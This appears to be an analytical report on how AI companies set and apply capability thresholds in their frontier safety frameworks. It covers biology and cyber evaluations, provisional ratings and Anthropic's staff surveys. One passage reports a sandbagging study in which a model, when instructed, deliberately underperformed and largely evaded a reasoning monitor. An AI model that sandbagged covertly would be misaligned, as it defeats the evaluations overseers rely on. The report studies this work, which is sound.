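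The objection is that Google could respond to a warning by raising the alert threshold. Setting the threshold in advance is useful because it limits what the company can decide later, when a finished model is waiting for release. That limit is much weaker if the company can then judge the model "distant" and raise the threshold. In the 100-task example, raising it from 32% to 42% would keep the allowance for chance but remove the whole allowance for progress.

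The framework doesn't define "distant". A gap in capability can look large and still close quickly, as the jump from six hard challenges to 11 showed. Google should measure distance partly in time, by asking whether a model could cross the gap before the next assessment. The framework also gives no numbers for the alert thresholds. Unless Google publishes them elsewhere, outsiders can't tell whether a later model stayed below an alert threshold because it was less dangerous than expected or because Google had raised the threshold.

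Something close to this happened with CBRN weapons before the clause existed. Deep Think reached the alert level in August 2025, Google revised its framework in September, and Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert level in November. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better on LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills, with a notable gain over Deep Think on its cloning questions. Its results on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments did not change significantly.

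Google explained that the new framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The old critical level covered significant help that substantially increased the ability of an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties. The new one also covers attackers with moderate resources, but requires the help to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Experts who tested Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time by summarising public information and seldom gave enough detail to act on. On nuclear topics, its answers were generally accurate and actionable, but contained little that wasn't already on the web.

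This is a reasonable basis for a lower rating, since high scores on biology questions don't show that a novice could build a weapon. But the model, the expert tests and the framework had all changed, so the result doesn't show which change explains the missing alert. Google could have found out by assessing Deep Think against the new alert threshold, or Gemini 3 Pro against the old one. It kept its CBRN protections in place for Gemini 3 Pro, which limited the harm a mistake could cause.

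Defining a threshold by real-world harm also makes it harder to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that scenario-based thresholds connect capabilities directly to harm, but that realistic and comprehensive scenarios are hard to define and evaluate. Google DeepMind calls its own estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because so little historical data exists. A company that recalibrates in this way may get a more relevant threshold but have more trouble telling which side of it a model is on.

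The clause is easier to defend when Google replaces a saturated test with a harder one than when it raises the required score on the same test. Google could answer much of the objection by publishing the old and new thresholds and scoring its last few models against both. It could also keep the old threshold for the model that set off the alert and apply the new one only to later models.

### Warning levels in other frameworks

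OpenAI's indicative thresholds look similar to Google's alerts, but they concern the model OpenAI has just tested, while Google's alerts are also meant to leave time before a later model reaches the critical level. OpenAI's commitment to start on safeguards early partly serves the same purpose. Anthropic's "sufficiently far away" test didn't include a separate warning level with its own response.

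METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that developers can adapt if their models are not yet at the frontier. It starts with cheap preliminary tests and includes "pre-hazard thresholds" as warning levels, in addition to thresholds for hazardous capabilities. A small developer can therefore put off the most expensive tests until its models are capable enough to need them.

Industry guidance lets companies choose what a threshold triggers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes developers as specifying the point at which a model's cyber capabilities may require "further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". If a threshold triggers only further assessment, a company whose model reaches it can still release the model without added protections, provided the new tests are reassuring. Safeguards triggered at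 the threshold protect users even while the company is still working out what the model can do.

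## Who carries the burden of proof

A test may show neither that a model has reached a capability threshold nor that it hasn't. In the earlier example of 100 hacking tasks with a threshold of 50%, a company that accepts a 5% chance of error can rule the capability out if the model solves 41 tasks or fewer, and rule it in if the model solves 59 or more. If the model solves 42 to 58, the company can do neither, so the decision depends on which of the two it has to show before it acts.

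### Three conventions

One convention is to add safeguards only once the company has shown that the model has the capability. Under this convention, a score from 42 to 58 doesn't lead to new safeguards. OpenAI followed it in April 2025, when its Safety Advisory Group determined that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were below High in every area, so "they did not trigger a Safeguards Report" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI added some protections anyway, but its framework didn't require it to treat the models as High.

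The opposite convention is to add safeguards unless the company has ruled the capability out, and so to treat any score of 42 or more as above the threshold. Anthropic followed this convention in version 2.2 of its policy, which said it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. In a footnote, Anthropic accepted that this might go on for "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk, even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

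A company can also add safeguards provisionally while it keeps testing, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and that "we may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections" if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. On the day of release, users get the same protection as under a strict rule-out convention, but the company has left open whether the model reaches the threshold and is supposed to return to that question.

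Who carries the burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. If a company needs safeguards only once its model is shown to be dangerous, it can avoid them by not running the hardest tests. Skipping those tests doesn't help if the company must keep safeguards in place until it shows the model is safe.

To show that a model was safe, Anthropic had to meet three requirements under Version 2.2. It had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most serious ways someone could misuse the model. It needed strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the skills needed for such misuse, including tests of versions without safety training and with the resources a realistic attacker would have. It also had to forecast informally how much scores would rise with further training and better elicitation before the next round of tests. Failing any of these requirements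 was enough to trigger the higher level, even if no test had shown anything dangerous.

### The Claude Opus 4 tests

Anthropic decided to use ASL-3 protections for its next top model before it had determined that they were necessary. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected that they would need refining in use.

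In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and its less capable sibling, Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, the company can be confident that it lacks the capability. A rule-in test has a higher bar and requires consistent success on tasks that would be worrying in themselves. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually involve trials with people, and most of Anthropic's tests were of the rule-out kind. These were the main scored tests for CBRN-3, all of them in biology:

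| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Up to 2.8× uplift acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Expert level on more than 80% of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
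| Designing DNA that evades screening | Full success for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Three of four | Approaching human level |

The weapon-planning trial came closest to measuring what the threshold describes. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for people without Claude, 42% for those with Sonnet 4, and 63% for those with Opus 4, but every participant made critical errors.

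Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the 2.8 limit that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the capability out. The data support that judgement, because the uplift would have reached 2.8 if the group without Claude had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, and Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on that average. If the margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6.

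The same trial could hardly have shown that the model had the capability. Even perfect plans would have scored only four times the 25% average, short of the fivefold threshold. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, could not have been met either if it means a difference in scores. A company that had to prove danger before strengthening its protections could have run this trial, got this result and released the model with its old protections.

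The other evidence was mixed. On the long virology tasks, where the model got credit for the best of five attempts, Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark once and landed once in the middle zone, which called for additional evaluation. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. On the weapons knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessors, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. The virology questions with images could no longer rule anything out because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts.

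Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* raises the question of whether these tests supported the move to ASL-3. The tests fall well short of proving that Opus 4 was dangerous. But Anthropic's policy required proof that the model was not dangerous, and a virology score above the rule-in mark made that very hard to provide.

Once Anthropic treated Opus 4 as past CBRN-3, it also had to show that the model didn't need ASL-4. The next threshold, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on creative biology questions, and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41. Opus 4 was clearly below the rule-out mark on four of six computational biology tasks. An expert who tested it for two days thought it was unlikely to help other experts much. Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 with confidence but called the creative biology result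 weak evidence, partly because a series of small gains can make it hard to tell when a model crosses a threshold.

### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had improved too little to approach CBRN-3. Its uplift was 1.70 times, not far above the 1.53 Anthropic reported for Sonnet 3.7. Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

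The evidence for ruling the capability out was less clear-cut. Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80% on both long virology tasks, so it too was in the range that called for more evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model remained below the rule-in threshold, but a test rules a capability out only when the score is below the rule-out threshold. The weapon-planning trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one. The company planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

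Sonnet 4's planning result was much more reassuring than Opus 4's. If the margins are standard deviations, the 95% interval for its uplift ends at about 2.5, below the 2.8 mark. If they are 95% intervals, it reaches about 3.0. Anthropic's decision was reasonable on the evidence as a whole, but it resolved the uncertainty in Sonnet 4's favor, whereas a strict rule-out convention would have counted it against the model.

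### What "precautionary and provisional" committed Anthropic to

Epoch AI quotes Anthropic describing its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional". As precautions, Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that check inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It offered rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get around a model's safeguards. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

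The provisional part was much less detailed. Anthropic promised more tests, but the announcement gave no deadline and did not name a test that would settle the question.

### OpenAI's biology ratings

As early as 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion. Text from the model was more persuasive than human writing in three of twelve comparisons, though not overall. Choosing the higher rating had little consequence for OpenAI, because its framework at the time allowed it to release models rated Medium. It could release a model rated High only if safeguards brought the rating down to Medium.

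The same framework applied in February 2025, when OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated it Medium for chemical and biological threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. But several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices", an ability that would have raised the rating to High. A version without safety training scored 62% on virology troubleshooting questions, well above the human average. On open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, however, the best deep research score was 28%, below the median expert's 42%.

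Two months later, OpenAI used almost the same words about o3 and again rated the model below High. Under version 2 of its framework, it could now release a High model with sufficient safeguards. In the system card, OpenAI forecast that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future" and said it was investing more in safeguards.

OpenAI changed its approach in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other software to complete tasks. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that recent improvements, which might look minor individually, could together take a model across it. This is a good answer to Anthropic's worry about small gains, because a company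 that compares each model only with the previous one may never see a gain large enough to act on.

The evidence had also changed slightly. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology troubleshooting questions and remained below the median expert on laboratory protocols. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found it roughly equal to o3 except on tasks that involved finding and combining many sources. SecureBio chose ten very hard questions of this kind because o3 usually failed them. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This suggests that the agent is better at such tasks, but a model no better than o3 would get at least four right about 5% of the time.

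Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential for it to help users, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of the model's mistakes could have set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

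GPT-5, released in August, gives the clearest evidence that the convention had changed more than the capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again reported no definitive evidence and described the model as one that "remains on the cusp". OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High primarily to be ready for more capable updates. SecureBio found that the model performed much like o3. It scored 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test (o3 scored 42.0%) and 53.7% on a test about human pathogens (o3 scored 58.3%). It beat o3 by one percentage point on a new set of troubleshooting questions.

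OpenAI rated o3 below High in April but treated a model with about the same biological ability as High in August. This was probably partly because OpenAI was still building up its safeguards in April, and by August it had already used them for ChatGPT agent. Anthropic likewise prepared its ASL-3 protections before applying them to Opus 4. A precautionary rating is much easier to give when the safeguards exist, so a company may be least cautious when its safeguards aren't ready.

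### Later findings on these ratings

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a finding that confirmed or withdrew these biology ratings. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers an update of Opus 4, lists tests for ruling out ASL-4 and some additional automated tests for ASL-3. Anthropic's log of policy updates, which runs to May 2026 in one version, includes a determination about a later model but none about Opus 4. OpenAI added a section on another subject to the GPT-5 card in April 2026 but kept the description of the model as "on the cusp".

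Companies can settle provisional ratings. Google withdrew its provisional CBRN rating for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think within about three months, and OpenAI confirmed its provisional cyber rating for Astra in less than one. The biology ratings probably stayed open because newer models arrived before they were settled. Once a company has built the safeguards and expects its next model to be more capable, it gains little by finding out whether the old model needed them.

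### Where version 3 puts the burden

Anthropic's rule-out convention became harder to apply as its models improved. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the company's threshold for a model that could take over all the work of one of its junior researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out this capability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments, including a staff survey, that were "more subjective than we would like".

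If Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold, the policy would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for any future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In effect, it decided that the model was below the threshold but still did part of what reaching the threshold would have required.

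Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the policy. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes Anthropic as calling the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic evaluated under the new version. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of that model's system card, Anthropic now focuses less on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk. When a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must discuss how this affects its previous Risk Report, which covers all its models.

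Under this system, Anthropic's burden of proof is now to argue publicly that the overall risk is acceptable. That is closer to what people outside the company want to know than whether a model has passed the CBRN-3 threshold. The policy still has thresholds, and Anthropic revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026.

The automatic link between an unresolved test and a higher level of protection seems to have weakened. Under version 2.2, failing to rule out CBRN-3 led to ASL-3, whatever else Anthropic believed about the model. In an overall assessment, the same failure is one consideration among many, and Anthropic decides how much weight to give it. This is one reason critics have accused the company of weakening its commitments.

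### Protection without a finding

Critics can object that provisional ratings let a company avoid making a finding. It is very hard to prove a company wrong when it has said only that it could not rule out a capability. The company gets credit for caution, never has to tell customers or regulators that its product can help a novice make a weapon, and can later drop the safeguards on its own judgement.

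Vague frameworks make this worse. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They found that the wording of many commitments made it difficult to predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept its word. A provisional rating with no end date gives outsiders even less to check.

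OpenAI's biology ratings are more open to this objection than Anthropic's. OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps novices, which a trial with novices would measure most directly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists such a trial only for Anthropic. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI relied on question sets, tasks the model attempted alone, and expert assessments. OpenAI may have lacked definitive evidence partly because it hadn't run the kind of study most likely to produce it.

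OpenAI's staff defended the rating by arguing that safeguards should not wait until a risk is proven. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it had activated the safeguards for ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence, and a colleague thought that releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends the decision as a model for other developers.

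Another argument for acting early rests on Anthropic's observation that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold. If safeguards had to wait for a determination, the models most likely to be dangerous would go without them the longest.

These arguments justify adding the safeguards, but not leaving open whether the model needs them. A company can add safeguards immediately and still commit to finding out. The answer also matters to people who use or regulate other models. xAI's Grok 4 scored within four percentage points of GPT-5 on three of the four SecureBio tests that both models took. If GPT-5 can help a novice make a weapon, Grok 4 may be able to as well, and regulators would want to know whether it has similar safeguards.

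A company could answer most of the objection if, when it announces a provisional rating, it also names the test that will settle the rating and a deadline for publishing the result. For Opus 4, a larger planning trial would have been an obvious candidate. If the margins in the original trial were standard deviations and the averages stayed the same, about 80 people per group would have been enough to establish that the uplift was below 2.8. The larger trial would have shown what people could plan on paper with the model's help, but not whether they could carry out the plan in a laboratory.

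## Settling a provisional rating with further tests

OpenAI has left one provisional cybersecurity rating open and settled another. Since February 2026 it has treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High without confirming that the model reaches that level. For Astra, OpenAI took 25 days to go from saying it "cannot rule out" Critical to making a determination.

### Tests that could only rule High out

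OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale or avoid discovery. It used three tests for these skills. In professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. CVE-Bench measures how reliably the model finds and exploits flaws in real web applications. Cyber Range simulates attacks on a whole network.

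A model had to do very well on all three tests to count as High, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes this as "necessary but not sufficient". The tests could therefore rule out a High rating but not establish one. Even Cyber Range, the most realistic of the three, had no hardened target with defenders who might interrupt the attack.

| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) |
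|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Below threshold | Level with GPT-5.3-Codex | Passed |
| CVE-Bench | Below threshold | 87% | 90%, passed |
| Cyber Range, 15 scenarios | 9 solved | 8 solved | 12 solved, passed |
| Irregular: network attacks | 37% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 41% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading defences | 43% | 52% | 53% |
| OpenAI's rating | Below High | Below High | Treated as High |

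The decision on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was fairly easy. The model fell short of the threshold on two of the three tests. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that it solved none of six hard challenges and saw no sign that it could automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Irregular may have somewhat underestimated the model, because the company had little time to experiment with the feature that lets it keep working after it fills its context window. OpenAI credited that feature with much of the model's improvement. The Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating but also asked for harder tests, faster work on safeguards, and continued checks that outside testers were getting the most out of OpenAI's models.

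Three months later, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model had reached High, though it had no "definitive evidence" of this.

Some of the evidence was weak. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored only three percentage points higher on CVE-Bench, the test of consistency. OpenAI ran each of 34 challenges three times, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily produce. The improvement on Cyber Range was more convincing. GPT-5.3-Codex solved two of the four scenarios OpenAI had added, while the two earlier Codex models solved none.

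Irregular's results were evidence against rating GPT-5.3-Codex High. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, matched or beat it in all three of Irregular's categories, although Irregular ran the two models with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many stages. But OpenAI's rule allowed a rating below High only if the model failed at least one of OpenAI's three tests, and it had failed none. Under a rule that required proof of danger, Irregular's results would have been a good case for leaving the model below High.

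OpenAI does not appear to have settled the rating since. By September, it had retired the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench because they were saturated, and it was still "treating" new models such as GPT-6 Sol as High. The definition of High makes a conclusive test difficult. Whether a model "removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations depends partly on what attackers are short of, which laboratory tests cannot show. Leaving the rating in place also caused little disruption because logged-in users kept the advanced cyber abilities by default, subject to monitoring, although a dispute followed over which other safeguards the rating required.

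### What each Astra test added

Critical is easier to test because much of its definition describes something a model can demonstrate: finding unknown flaws in hardened systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's tests of Astra came progressively closer to this description.

The public benchmark, ExploitBench, was furthest from it. It contains 41 known flaws in the V8 engine, and the model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that instead. Such recall would help an attacker whose target had not installed updates, but it doesn't show that a model can discover new flaws.

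OpenAI drew the 20 flaws in its internal version from disclosures after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, so memory of old flaws could not explain all of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. But the new set still covered only V8 and, like the original, included only flaws that people had already found. The two unknown flaws Astra used along the way were a sign that it could do more than the benchmark required.

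Two other new tests supported this. In one, the model had to work out how 19 programs functioned without seeing their source code. The programs were privately written, which made contamination unlikely. With four attempts at each of 262 challenges, Astra solved 99% and Sol solved 69%. The other test, Sandbox Bench, had 22 targets, and in all but one the flaw was previously unknown. Astra broke into ten and Sol into one. That difference is too large to be explained by chance, but OpenAI chose these targets to find weak spots in its first layer of defences rather than to represent the hardened systems in the definition.

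The expert-led assessments tested the definition most directly. Astra worked on widely used, hardened software, with web access, source code, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. People who use AI to look for flaws usually direct the work, and a success with that kind of direction would not have shown that the model could manage "without human intervention".

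Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the hardened operating system within 12 hours. Without the experts' check, OpenAI might have counted an attack on a weakened browser as proof of Critical capability.

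Two successes are weak evidence about the "many" systems in the definition. A model able to break only 22% of such systems would have about a 5% chance of breaking two chosen at random. OpenAI also wrote that it ran "several" long assessments on real targets but described results for only these two, so readers can't tell whether Astra failed against others.

Irregular ran a broader set of tests. On its FrontierCyber suite, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Some of the successful attacks exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Astra also solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and that Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

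Irregular and OpenAI may have used different targets, time limits or definitions of "fully hardened", so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Together, the findings support the determination, as long as "many" doesn't mean "most". A 22% success rate across the world's hardened critical systems would still mean success against a very large number of them.

### What would have ruled Critical out

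OpenAI does not appear to have said beforehand what result would clear Astra. In its 7 August announcement, it repeated the definition of Critical and promised more testing, but did not name a score or a failed attack that would be enough.

The Astra system card lists four biology tests for the Critical level, each with a preliminary indicative threshold. One test involves predicting how mutations change a protein's function. Its threshold was 0.60, and Astra's best score was 0.40. Astra stayed below all four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. The card describes no equivalent thresholds for the cyber tests.

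The closest thing to a cyber criterion came from decisions on earlier models. *How good is GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity*, a post by the security vendor MindFort, quotes OpenAI's April 2026 system card as reporting that GPT-5.5 did not independently produce "a functional full chain exploit", meaning a complete working attack. In June, OpenAI gave a similar reason for rating GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical. Sol had found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in Chromium and Firefox, but had not combined them into a complete attack "under the conditions tested".

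A reader in August could have inferred that Astra would be below Critical if it also failed to build a complete attack on a hardened browser. This was a sensible criterion, but OpenAI had not committed to it, and it didn't specify the test conditions, which can decide the result. If the experts had stopped Astra's browser test after 24 hours, they would have recorded a failure. OpenAI doesn't report giving Sol the same time and number of assistants, so Astra may have done better partly because it had more time or more assistants. But Sol succeeded only once on Sandbox Bench, while Astra succeeded ten times, which suggests that most of the difference between the two models was real.

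A failure would also have been harder to trust than a success. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A working attack doesn't raise this problem, because a model can't fake a break-in that experts have checked.

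Even with genuine failures, showing that Astra couldn't attack "many" systems would have taken a long time. If it had failed against ten hardened systems chosen at random, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would still have been about 26%. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 systems without a single success, and each system takes a day or more to test with experts watching. A company can save effort by starting with easier targets, since a model that can't break those is unlikely to break harder ones. That probably works for a model well below the threshold, but Astra was already succeeding on the easier targets.

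OpenAI could still have set a practical rule on 7 August by listing the targets, the hours and computing power for each, and the number of complete attacks that would count as "many". Without such a rule, it was free to choose the standard after seeing the results. But it chose the more restrictive rating, so there is little reason to suspect that it moved the standard to suit itself. That risk is greater when a company announces that a model has been cleared.

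### The halt clause and the August pauses

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed development during August but did not halt it. Some of the slowdown was a response to the Hugging Face break-in in July rather than to Astra's rating.

| Measure | Timing | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
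| Pause of research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Began right after the break-in, lifted case by case | July incident |
| Pause of reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | July incident |
| Pause of Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | From 7 August, many jobs still paused on 18 August | Astra's rating |
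| Monitoring of all Astra use involving tools | From 7 August | Astra's rating |
| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Probably both |
| Hold on some smaller experimental runs | Still in place on 1 September | Not stated |

OpenAI's accounts of the causes differ. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company told journalists on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that after the incident it had paused training, including some of Astra's, to harden its systems.

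The order of events supports the second account for the two-week pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), an OpenAI employee told a security conference earlier that week, before OpenAI announced Astra's rating, that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The cause of the longest hold is less clear. OpenAI held back the run, which was meant for future versions of Astra, while it set stricter requirements for the training environment. Either event could have justified those requirements. Chief executive Sam Altman's explanation also fits both events. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

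Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends partly on when the halt clause took effect. Forlini says the framework committed OpenAI to pause once a model reached the threshold. OpenAI did not determine that this had happened until 1 September, the same day it published the safeguards it considered necessary and judged them sufficient for release. On this reading, the duty to halt ended as soon as it began. Before then, a less strict provision applied, which requires additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. OpenAI's measures in August appear to meet it.

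A stricter reading would apply the halt from 7 August, when OpenAI had good reason to think that Astra might be Critical. On that reading, OpenAI would have fallen short, at least at first, because it let Astra training and evaluations continue where they met the new controls, and kept running smaller-scale training. On 28 August, four days before the determination, it restarted its largest run. The restart would have complied only if OpenAI had by then specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The company wrote that it had put new safety and security requirements in place first, but outsiders couldn't check them against that standard because the framework doesn't define it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about version 2, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

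A good argument for the partial pause is that a complete halt, if "development" includes testing, would have prevented the expert-led assessments that settled the rating. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, so that it could resume before the rest. The argument is weaker for the large training run, because OpenAI could find out what Astra could already do without it. Waiting four more days would have let OpenAI finish the determination and publish the safeguards before it resumed training a more capable successor.

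## Staff surveys and expert judgement when tests stop discriminating

Experts could check that Astra's attack on a browser worked, but it is much harder to check whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, which involves weeks of loosely defined work with other people. Anthropic had to judge this because, under version 2.2 of its policy, a model that could do all the work of a remote junior researcher would reach the AI R&D-4 threshold. The company worried that models able to do AI research by themselves could speed up progress so much that its risk assessment methods might stop working.

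Anthropic tested models on small pieces of the job to rule out that they could do all of it. A high score settled little, because a model might do well on short, clearly defined tasks and still be unable to run a project. By late 2025, Anthropic's models were getting high scores.

### How the tests ran out

The main tests came from two suites. The first five rows of the table are from one suite. The last row is the overall score on the other, which includes scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on.

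| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× | 34× | 52× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.71 | 5.86 | 4.55 |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 69% | 66% | 77% |
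| Research tasks like Anthropic's own | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 passed the cut-off on the research tasks by 0.004. Anthropic had set this cut-off conservatively, so that a lower score would rule out AI R&D-4 and a higher one would call for "closer scrutiny". Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher in February 2026, and Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests were saturated and no longer helped rule out the capability.

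Both models still fell short on the compiler and the hard forecasting task. One clear failure could in principle rule out the capability, since a replacement for a researcher needs every essential skill. But a new researcher might struggle with the compiler too, since reaching the cut-off would take a person about 40 hours by Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic did not base its determination on either task.

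The code-speed test also showed how much a score can depend on elicitation. Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, and 427 times faster with experimental scaffolding. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with about eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours, so the first result fell just short of the eight-hour level and the second exceeded the 40-hour level.

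### What Anthropic asked its staff

With the tests saturated, Anthropic surveyed its own researchers and engineers. For Opus 4.5, it recruited 18 people, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its coding tool. Each spent more than two hours judging how well the model could do their work. Anthropic had decided in advance to rule out the capability if fewer than half thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold.

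None of the 18 respondents thought the model had reached the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement with significant caveats. The rule was lenient, because Anthropic would still have counted the capability as ruled out if eight of the 18 had said the model could replace a junior researcher. The median estimate of the productivity boost was twofold (a 100% improvement), but the mean was 3.2-fold, so using the mean would have reversed the result on productivity.

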